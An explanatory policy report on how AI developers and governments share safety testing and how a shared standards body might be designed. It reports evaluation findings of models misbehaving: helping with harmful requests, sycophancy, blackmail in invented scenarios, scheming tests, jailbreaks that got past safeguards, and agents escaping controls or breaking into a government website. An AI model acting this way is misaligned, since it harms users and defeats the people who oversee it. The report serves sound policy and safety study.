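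A member that left would lose something more useful, which is information from its rivals. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
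- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking or biological weapons

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of this kind, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies. It did not report how many warnings each member had contributed. Because sharing is voluntary, a company could learn from the others' warnings while holding back its own. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

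The Forum has also helped pay for tests that every developer can use. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with photographs and micrographs, that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. But a developer that runs the test on its own model still decides how to respond to a worrying score.

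The Forum has also drafted common rules on disclosure. A March 2025 paper sorts biological test results into those developers should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. The paper reflects preliminary thinking across the member companies and leaves each company to apply the rules itself. Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may want something stronger. They are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

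### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. Anthropic's report is Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI's report (OpenAI, 2025) has a similar title.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
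|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What the tests looked for | Help with crime, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, ability to evade monitoring | Obedience to the right instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| Access | The public interface for programmers, with some outer safety filters relaxed | The same |
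| Model's private reasoning | Not available | OpenAI quotes examples |

Both companies relaxed filters that sit outside their models and block some dangerous requests or answers. This let the testers see how the models themselves behaved, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could have obtained from ChatGPT or Claude.

Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in about 1,000 conversations with each model, plus 250 longer ones, and had another copy of Claude score the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often agreed to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making drugs, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

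Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned". They rated o3 as good as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. They are less clear about o4-mini, which they group with o3 in the summary but later describe as worse on many measures. In invented scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models.

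OpenAI found the Claude models very good at following the instructions that should take priority. In one test, the model had to protect a password from users who tried to trick it, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and got more answers right, but also made many more false statements.

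To test for scheming, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research built 13 scenarios in which a model could gain by deceiving someone. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and then had a strong reason to use it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two developers' models. Each developer's best and worst results came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

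### How far the results can be trusted

Neither company claimed that the exercise showed whose models were safer. Both said they knew their own models better than the other's and had used their tests with few changes.

The tests also targeted known faults in the testers' own models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around problems it had seen in Claude, and OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Such tests may miss faults that only a rival's model has. A shared body could avoid this by collecting known faults from every member and testing every model for all of them.

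Some apparent failures were grading errors. In the jailbreak test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden requests to each model in about 20 disguised versions, and an automatic grader marked the answers. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. For example, when a landlord asked how to hide discrimination, Opus 4 explained how to treat all tenants fairly, and the grader marked this as a failure.

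Anthropic had a similar problem when it gave OpenAI's models instructions for using software tools in a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 per cent of conversations.

Such mistakes matter little in a research exercise, but a body that could delay a release would have to be more careful. If it relied on the automatic grades, it might punish a developer for a safe answer. It would need people to check disputed results and a way for developers to challenge them.

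### Why the exchange was not much of a commitment

All the models were already on sale, so neither company had to decide whether to hold one back. The companies also hadn't promised to withdraw or fix their models if they did badly. Any paying customer could have done much of the same testing, except the tests that required relaxed filters.

Bad results could still have embarrassed the companies. But by the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, and each reported that its newer model had improved on some of the weaknesses. A bad report on a model about to go on sale would be much more damaging, so a developer would have more reason to refuse the test or dispute the findings.

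The exercise showed that direct competitors can test each other's models without handing them over. Both reports criticised the tester's own models as well as the rival's, which is some evidence against a private agreement to soften criticism. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and outsiders cannot tell whether this changed the reports.

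OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and hoped the exercise would be a model for the industry. Bowman and colleagues were glad to have taken part but expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers. Neither company set a date for a second round, and none appears to have followed.

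### The American government as a shared tester

A government office can test and compare several developers' models without belonging to any developer. The United States has had such an office since the Biden administration, originally called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 replaced "AI" in the name with "Super Intelligence". The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

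Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI's agreements therefore cover xAI, which the Frontier Model Forum does not.

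The agreements let officials test models before and after release. Developers often send versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and some tests can take place in classified facilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

This is a larger concession than anything in the 2025 exchange, because developers are letting an outsider see models they could otherwise keep secret, early enough that the results could still affect the release. But they do so voluntarily, and NIST describes the purpose as informing the government and encouraging "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no power to delay or forbid a release. NIST also did not break down the 40 evaluations by company, so a rival could not tell whether one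 developer had submitted every new model and another only a few.

Testing without a veto can still influence a developer if officials might act on the results in some other way. In the example of the withheld model, the developer loses 100 by waiting and an average of 20 by releasing. Suppose officials know that the model failed, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they will respond to its release with an export ban that would lose the developer 1,000. The average loss from releasing rises to 120, so the developer waits. But a developer with allies in the White House might put the chance of a ban near zero and release the model.

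The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which makes it less useful to rivals and customers. By August 2026, Congress was asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

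Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the centre could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, but a rival that doubts the centre's independence will learn little from a good result, even if the tests were well funded.

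The centre still produces guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their controls during training or testing. The three bodies advise developers to make sure an agent is contained before it resumes work, and to notify the government.

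The White House has kept its own testing plans secret too. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to break-ins by AI agents a few weeks earlier. Officials did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when testing would begin, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). There is good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but if the rules are secret as well, the public can't tell whether a developer has followed them.

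### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre, according to Associated Press figures. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it is not a regulator, so it cannot order them to hold back a model.

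In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the institutes published their report on 19 November. The finding was not a strong reason to stop the release, because other models of the time had the same weakness and this one was much less capable than those of 2026. Even if the finding had been more serious, Anthropic would still have decided whether to release the model.

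The British institute has also published results without identifying the developers. In May 2024 it found that five models, which it named only by colour, were all vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. Readers couldn't use the results to choose a safer supplier or put pressure on a particular company.

### Who can observe, decide, publish and punish

| | Who observes | Who decides on release | Who publishes | Who can punish |
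|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members see what others choose to share | Each developer | The Forum publishes guidance, while warnings stay among members | Nobody, under the published membership rules |
| 2025 cross-evaluation | Each company tested the other's public models | Not at issue, as the models were on sale | Each tester, after showing the other its results | Nobody, apart from customers who disliked the results |
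| American centre | Officials, sometimes before release and with safeguards removed | Each developer | The centre, which had stopped publishing test reports by August 2026 | Other parts of government, under separate laws |
| British institute | Officials, when a developer gives them access | Each developer | The institute, sometimes after release or without naming developers | Not the institute |

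## What designs for a shared body have been proposed?

A developer can fail any of today's shared tests and still release its model. Since 2023, researchers, officials and developers have proposed shared bodies with very different powers to change this. Some would only organise testing, while others could make several companies stop work at once.

The easiest way to compare the proposals is to ask how a dangerous model would be handled under each. The main questions are who would decide to check the model, who would learn the result, who would choose what happens next, and whether the developer could avoid the check or leave the body.

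### A consortium to organise the testing

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation with AI developers and outside testers as members. At the time, few outside groups tested frontier models, and each made its own arrangements with developers and governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six known testers, of which only the Alignment Research Center had publicly known partners among the developers (Anthropic and OpenAI). The testers concentrated on extreme dangers such as deception and hacking, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this neglected other large-scale harms, such as damage to supply chains or financial stability.

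A central consortium would also reduce negotiation. If five developers, six testing groups and four governments each had to deal with every organisation of the other two kinds, there would be $5\times6+5\times4+6\times4=74$ separate relationships. If they all dealt only with the consortium, there would be 15.

The consortium would decide which risks most needed testing, pass the work to accredited testers and produce standards from the results. It could also coordinate the response when testers found something dangerous. Because it could see everyone's work, it might notice that four groups were testing for hacking and nobody was testing for some other danger.

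A consortium like this would make it harder to hide a dangerous model, but would do little to stop its release. Unless a developer had signed a stronger agreement, it could release a model despite a bad test result. It could also leave the consortium. In terms of the earlier theoretical model, the consortium raises the chance of catching a cheat, but developers would still have little to lose by leaving.

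### Stopping together when one model fails

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, start from the bad result. They ask what developers should do once a test has found a dangerous ability, and propose a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
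3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Experts analyse the dangerous ability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

The unusual step is stopping companies whose own models have not failed. One reason for it is that if one company's model has a new dangerous ability, rivals building similar models may soon produce it too. The other is that a developer loses less by pausing if its rivals can't use the time to take its customers.

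Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause. The voluntary version relies only on public pressure. A developer that fails its own test can keep the failure secret, so neither the public nor its rivals can react to it.

In another version, the developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. They can then hold one another to the agreement, but each still has to trust the others' reports of their own tests. If all the developers instead use the same auditor, and agree to pause whenever any of their models fails, nobody has to rely on a competitor to report a failure, because the auditor already knows about it. In the last version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities, so a company cannot escape the duty by leaving an agreement.

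All four versions need a clear definition of "related" work. Suppose one company's model fails a test for hacking. A rival training a model to write ordinary software may be teaching it many of the same skills, but will have a strong commercial reason to argue that its work is unrelated. Someone other than the rival has to decide what counts as related, preferably before any model fails a test.

A joint pause also affects companies unequally. A three-month stop might delay $3 billion of sales for the leading developer and $100 million for a company a year behind. The company behind might welcome the pause as a chance to catch up, depending on which work it is allowed to continue. The leader can foresee this and demand a narrow rule. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but name practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

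### A board that inspects the auditors

The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues focuses on whether outsiders can trust the auditors. They want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. American companies still hire their own auditors, but the board inspects the auditors' work and can punish them for doing it badly.

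The AI version would work similarly, with private firms, some of them non-profits, auditing the developers. The board would write the audit standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke the accreditation of a firm that ignored them. Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation, so that a firm might qualify for some kinds of audit and not others.

A fixed yearly inspection would suit AI badly, so one proposal combines three kinds of check. Auditors would regularly examine things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as how a model responds to customers' programs. If the company connected an audited model to powerful new tools, for example, the monitoring could flag the change.

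The threat of losing accreditation gives an auditor a reason to be strict. Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth 10 by overlooking a fault, but losing its accreditation would cost it 200 in future business. The accrediting board then has to catch only one such case in 20 to remove the financial incentive to overlook faults.

Nothing similar forces the developer to act on the auditor's findings. The company can still release a model after its board has read the full report and learned that the auditor considers the model dangerous. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on demands from outside the company to give audits force. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, with especially strict rules for health and defence, and could require suppliers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer that depends on government buyers couldn't easily refuse an audit, though one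 that sells mostly to the public would lose less by refusing.

### A treaty with power to pause

A government can stop a company without the company's agreement, and a treaty could commit many governments to doing so on the same terms. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier treaty proposals and added their own. Under their proposal, any developer that wanted to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have its model, information security and management audited. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

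The authority to pause development matters because most of the other designs apply only when a company wants to sell something. A treaty with this authority would also cover a developer that uses a dangerous model internally.

Computing is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and outsiders can see large data centres. But the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ enormously on the amount:

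| Proposal or law | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | $10^{21}$ |
| Bilge | $10^{23}$ |
| Trager and colleagues | $10^{24}$ |
| PauseAI; the European Union's AI Act | $10^{25}$ |
| Biden's 2023 executive order | $10^{26}$ |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. Any fixed figure also becomes outdated as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs $8\times10^{25}$ operations today would need only $10^{25}$ in three years. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that member states review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest that thresholds might need revising every couple of months.

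An institute with this power would also need to know what evidence justifies a pause. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of a dangerous task, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. He suggests developing tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners could build one with a model's help.

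Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to provide evidence that its model is safe, rather than the institutes having to prove that it is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, which may be most of the time, the developer would then have to wait instead of carrying on while the institutes investigate. This rule gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate with the tests, but it could also stop a harmless model for as long as nobody knows how to show that it is harmless.

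A company cannot withdraw from a treaty that its government has joined. It could move its training to a country outside the treaty, although a large data centre is hard to move, or it could lobby its government to withdraw. Treaties usually allow withdrawal at short notice, so how hard it is to leave depends on how much the state would lose. A state with a leading AI company may be the most tempted to leave.

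Some proposals in the review go further and put the most dangerous work in a single international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would let only this laboratory train models using more than $10^{24}$ operations. This would remove the problem of making rivals' promises credible, because no one else would be building the largest models. But governments would have to agree on who controls the laboratory, which seems much harder than agreeing on an audit.

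### Hassabis's plan for an American standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the first of these proposals to come from the head of a leading developer. He proposed an American standards body based on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. The previous month, the Trump administration had used an export order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call", according to The Next Web's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 until the government approved it. The companies had found that the government could already stop a release without any agreed test or procedure.

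In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes using test scores to decide which companies the body covers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any company whose model reached the threshold score on them would count as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its nationality and whether or not it published the model's weights. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The designation is also meant to carry prestige, so that companies have a reason to seek it.

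A threshold based on capability avoids relying on an outdated computing limit, because it covers any capable model, however little computing the model needed. But nobody can be sure that a model has reached the threshold until somebody has tested it, and by then the model already exists. A computing limit lets an inspector get involved before training starts.

Under the plan, developers would at first voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release, and could presumably still release a model that did badly. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the tests related to national security.

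Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a developer that handed over its model three days before release would satisfy the wording of the voluntary stage, which would leave little time for testing. The body would need a minimum period, or the right to say that it had not finished.

Because developers would help design the first tests, they could train their models to do well on them. Hassabis therefore wants the body to build up its own secret tests and update them, perhaps every quarter. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say in the plan who would judge this or by what vote.

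In the voluntary stage, a developer could leave just by no longer sharing its models. In the mandatory stage, leaving would mean giving up the American market, which would probably deter developers more than any membership fee, bond or certificate could. A developer could still use a model inside the company, because the test would control only deployment in the market.

Anthropic's Amodei wanted the government to have more power from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his idea to the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft, because the AI regulator could block models as soon as it was set up. Hassabis would wait until the tests had been shown to work before letting them block a model. Waiting would keep a poor test from blocking a harmless model. But it would also give a developer that disliked its results a reason to keep arguing that the tests were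 not ready, and the voluntary stage could go on for years.

### The White House plan that stalled

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House seemed interested. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order followed but did not win enough support inside the administration.

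李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took a larger role.

This condition gives objecting companies something close to a veto. A developer that expects strict standards to hurt it can prevent them by refusing to agree, without even joining the talks. Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House accord in September, but that accord gives no shared body power over a release.

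### Keeping rules, equipment and testing apart

Before the White House plan stalled, three technology-policy experts warned that a body modelled on FINRA could fail if officials got its details wrong. Two of them had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the government's standards agency. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, proposes dividing the work into three functions, with separate organisations and funding.

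In one proposed design, an organisation that takes no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. A second organisation would build and maintain shared testing equipment, which developers could pay for. MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs common benchmarks, is a possible host for the equipment. Running the evaluations would be a third function, separate from the other two.

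For a hacking test, the organisation writing the standards would decide that a model fails if it can break into a certain kind of network without help. The equipment organisation would build a realistic copy of such a network, and an evaluator would run the model on it. A developer could delay new equipment by threatening to withdraw its money, but it could not use that threat to make the standard easier to pass.

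The separation also makes it easier to shift blame. If the model fails, the developer can blame the definition, the copied network or the evaluator, and each of the three organisations can blame the others, so somebody has to be responsible for the final result.

The article also raises a problem that FINRA never had. A body that sees every developer's unreleased models, and knows how they could help with hacking or weapons, would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Some of its findings would have to stay secret. It may need to work with intelligence agencies to examine the most serious dangers, but if it works too closely with them, the public and allied governments may stop trusting it.

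Independence would not help much without guaranteed access. Developers currently give outsiders access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, so they can decide differently for the next release. The three experts therefore treat access as among the choices officials must settle in advance. In a voluntary body, the membership agreement would have to guarantee access. Otherwise, a developer could remain a member while withholding its most worrying model.

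### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

With the government plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to organise a body themselves. They had been discussing one before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after his call, OpenAI confirmed that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

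Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information later that month. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, though some of their representatives hoped it would later be connected to the government.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its planned functions:

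- support outside organisations that test models before release
- set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how developers' voluntary safety promises should work in practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors of models and companies

The authority's work on existing promises could be useful because each developer has so far decided for itself what its promises meant. For example, if a company has promised to test its models "before deployment", the authority could decide that deployment includes use by the company's own staff. A member that disagreed would have to do so openly.

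Common qualifications for auditors could also help with the White House accord, whose signatories promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. But if the authority starts only in early 2027, those companies will have chosen their auditors before any shared standard exists. The authority may then have to either declare a founding company's auditor unqualified or set a standard that all the existing auditors already meet.

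The founders had not settled whether the authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, lacked the resources to test models thoroughly, and wanted the authority to run additional tests. If both bodies tested the same models, a developer could face twice the work, or could publicise only the better result. To avoid this, the two bodies would have to divide the work or agree to publish their results together.

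李 reports that the founders did not expect Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models were capable enough. The authority would choose the benchmarks for deciding this, and some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to competitors. It is also unclear how an authority without legal backing could apply its standards to a company that had not joined.

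The authority's powers over its members are just as uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the authority is modeled on FINRA, but that the reports do not describe any enforcement powers. The law requires brokers to join FINRA. Without a similar law for AI developers, a developer expelled from the authority could keep selling its models.

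The founders' candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was on a list of possible chairs. The working group had not contacted every candidate. A well-known chair could resign in public if the founders ignored her, which might give her some influence even if the authority had no formal powers.

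As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced the authority's launch. A news aggregator claimed that it already existed, but this is unconfirmed. In October, Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, was still saying that the world would eventually need an international standards body (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*).

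### Laws that approve or require outside verifiers

Legislators can give a private body some of the force that the Standards Authority lacks. They can approve outside verifiers and reward developers for using them, or they can require developers to be checked.

California's SB 813 took the first approach. Under a 2025 version of the bill, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, but a certificate would help a developer defend itself if it were sued over an injury or damaged property.

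Such a defence motivates a developer only as far as it fears lawsuits. In the example of the withheld model, the developer expected accidents to cost it 20. A certificate that halved that would save it 10, far too little to justify a delay that loses it 100. For a product with expected damages of 300, the same certificate would save 150, and a developer might well accept a delay to get it. A legal defence may therefore work better for a medical or childcare product than for a hacking ability whose victims could never trace the harm to a particular model.

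The attorney general would also have to monitor the certifiers, because a certificate from a lenient one would give a developer legal protection without making its model safer. The power to withdraw approval of a certifier is therefore as important as the power to grant it.

As proposed in 2025, AB 1405, another California bill, would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by auditors. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but would not by itself make any developer hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also deal with outside verifiers.

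An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A requirement like this prevents developers from avoiding the audit, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from releasing a model that the auditor considers dangerous. To do that, the law also has to state what happens after a bad result.

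Australia announced a broader plan on 10 November 2026, the same day it published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluations and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government had not yet published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds for deciding which companies were covered. A developer could avoid the duty by leaving Australia, and would lose much less business than if it left the United States.

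### Who could stop a model

| Design | Who joins | What triggers a check | Who can stop a model | How a developer gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation consortium | Developers and testers | The consortium's priorities | Each developer | It resigns |
| Coordinated pausing with one auditor | Developers that agree to use the same auditor | A test of any member's model | The agreement stops every member after one failure | It ends the contract, if the terms allow |
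| Board that inspects auditors | Auditing firms, with developers as their clients | Regular dates, new releases, incidents, automatic monitoring | Each developer | It refuses audits and loses buyers who require them |
| Treaty network | States | Training above a computing threshold | Government institutes | It moves abroad, or its state withdraws |
| Hassabis's mandatory stage | Any company whose model reaches the benchmarks | A planned release | The standards body, for the American market | It gives up that market |
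| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with others undecided | A planned release | Each developer, unless the founders add powers | The terms are undecided |

The proposed designs take the final decision away from the developer only if they rely on new government legislation or a binding contract that rivals can enforce.

### The withheld model under two of the designs

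In the example of the withheld model, the developer loses 100 by waiting and 20 by releasing. Suppose the developer belongs to the Standards Authority, with the functions its founders have planned, and an outside organisation tests the model to a common standard and finds the fault. Those functions don't change either loss, so the developer releases the model. If the authority could also withdraw a certificate, and losing it would drive away customers worth 50, the developer would lose 70 by releasing and would still release. The certificate would have to be worth more than 80 for the developer to wait.

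Now suppose that the developer and its rival have instead agreed to coordinated pausing with a common auditor. The auditor tells the rival about the failure, and both companies hold back their models. Waiting now loses the developer perhaps 30, because its customers have no better model to switch to. But if it breaks the agreement, it will be the only one selling a new model, and it may win customers from the rival. The penalty needed to stop it depends on how many it would win:

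| What the other company does | Developer waits | Developer releases | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival releases its model | −100 | −20 | More than 80 |
| Rival pauses, and releasing alone would win 40 | −30 | +40 − 20 = +20 | More than 50 |
| Rival pauses, and releasing alone would win 100 | −30 | +100 − 20 = +80 | More than 110 |

A joint pause therefore makes the promise easier to keep only if the developer would not win too many customers by breaking it. A company might win few customers if people knew it had released a model that failed its test, so the auditor has a reason to publish failures as well as report them to members.

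The rival has an even stronger incentive to break the agreement. Its own model may have passed, so it expects no accidents. If it also loses 30 by waiting, and could take business worth 100 by releasing alone, it gains 130 by breaking the agreement. It had a good reason to sign in January, when it didn't know whose model would fail, but by June it knows. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter a company that has done nothing wrong.

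## Who should choose and pay the evaluators, and decide what is published?

Developers that agree to pause together rely on an evaluator to tell them when a model has failed. If the company with the failed model chose that evaluator, pays it and can edit its report, rivals may doubt that they would hear about the failure.

### What a pass from a lenient evaluator is worth

Suppose half of all new models are safe, and every evaluator passes 95 per cent of the safe ones. A strict evaluator passes 10 per cent of the unsafe models, while a lenient one passes 80 per cent. Passing the strict evaluator raises the chance that a model is safe from 50 to 90 per cent, since $0.95/(0.95+0.10) \approx 0.90$. Passing the lenient one raises it only to 54 per cent.

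If outsiders can't tell which kind of evaluator the developer hired, and think both equally likely, a pass leaves them 68 per cent sure that the model is safe. A developer with a safe model and a strict evaluator therefore loses much of the benefit of passing, just because outsiders suspect the evaluator might not be strict. So it has its own reason to let somebody else choose the evaluator.

Evaluators can depend on a developer for more than fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also list owning shares in the company and hoping for a later job there. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. AI evaluators usually also need the developer's permission to see its unreleased models.

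### An experiment with pollution auditors

The clearest evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

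They left the old system in place at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and made these changes at the others:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent staff went back to some factories, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

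Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particulates, the dust and soot from a chimney, but repeated measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

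The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The regulator could punish a factory, even by closing it, so an honest report could have serious consequences. An honest report on an AI model would have less effect where no regulator can act on it.

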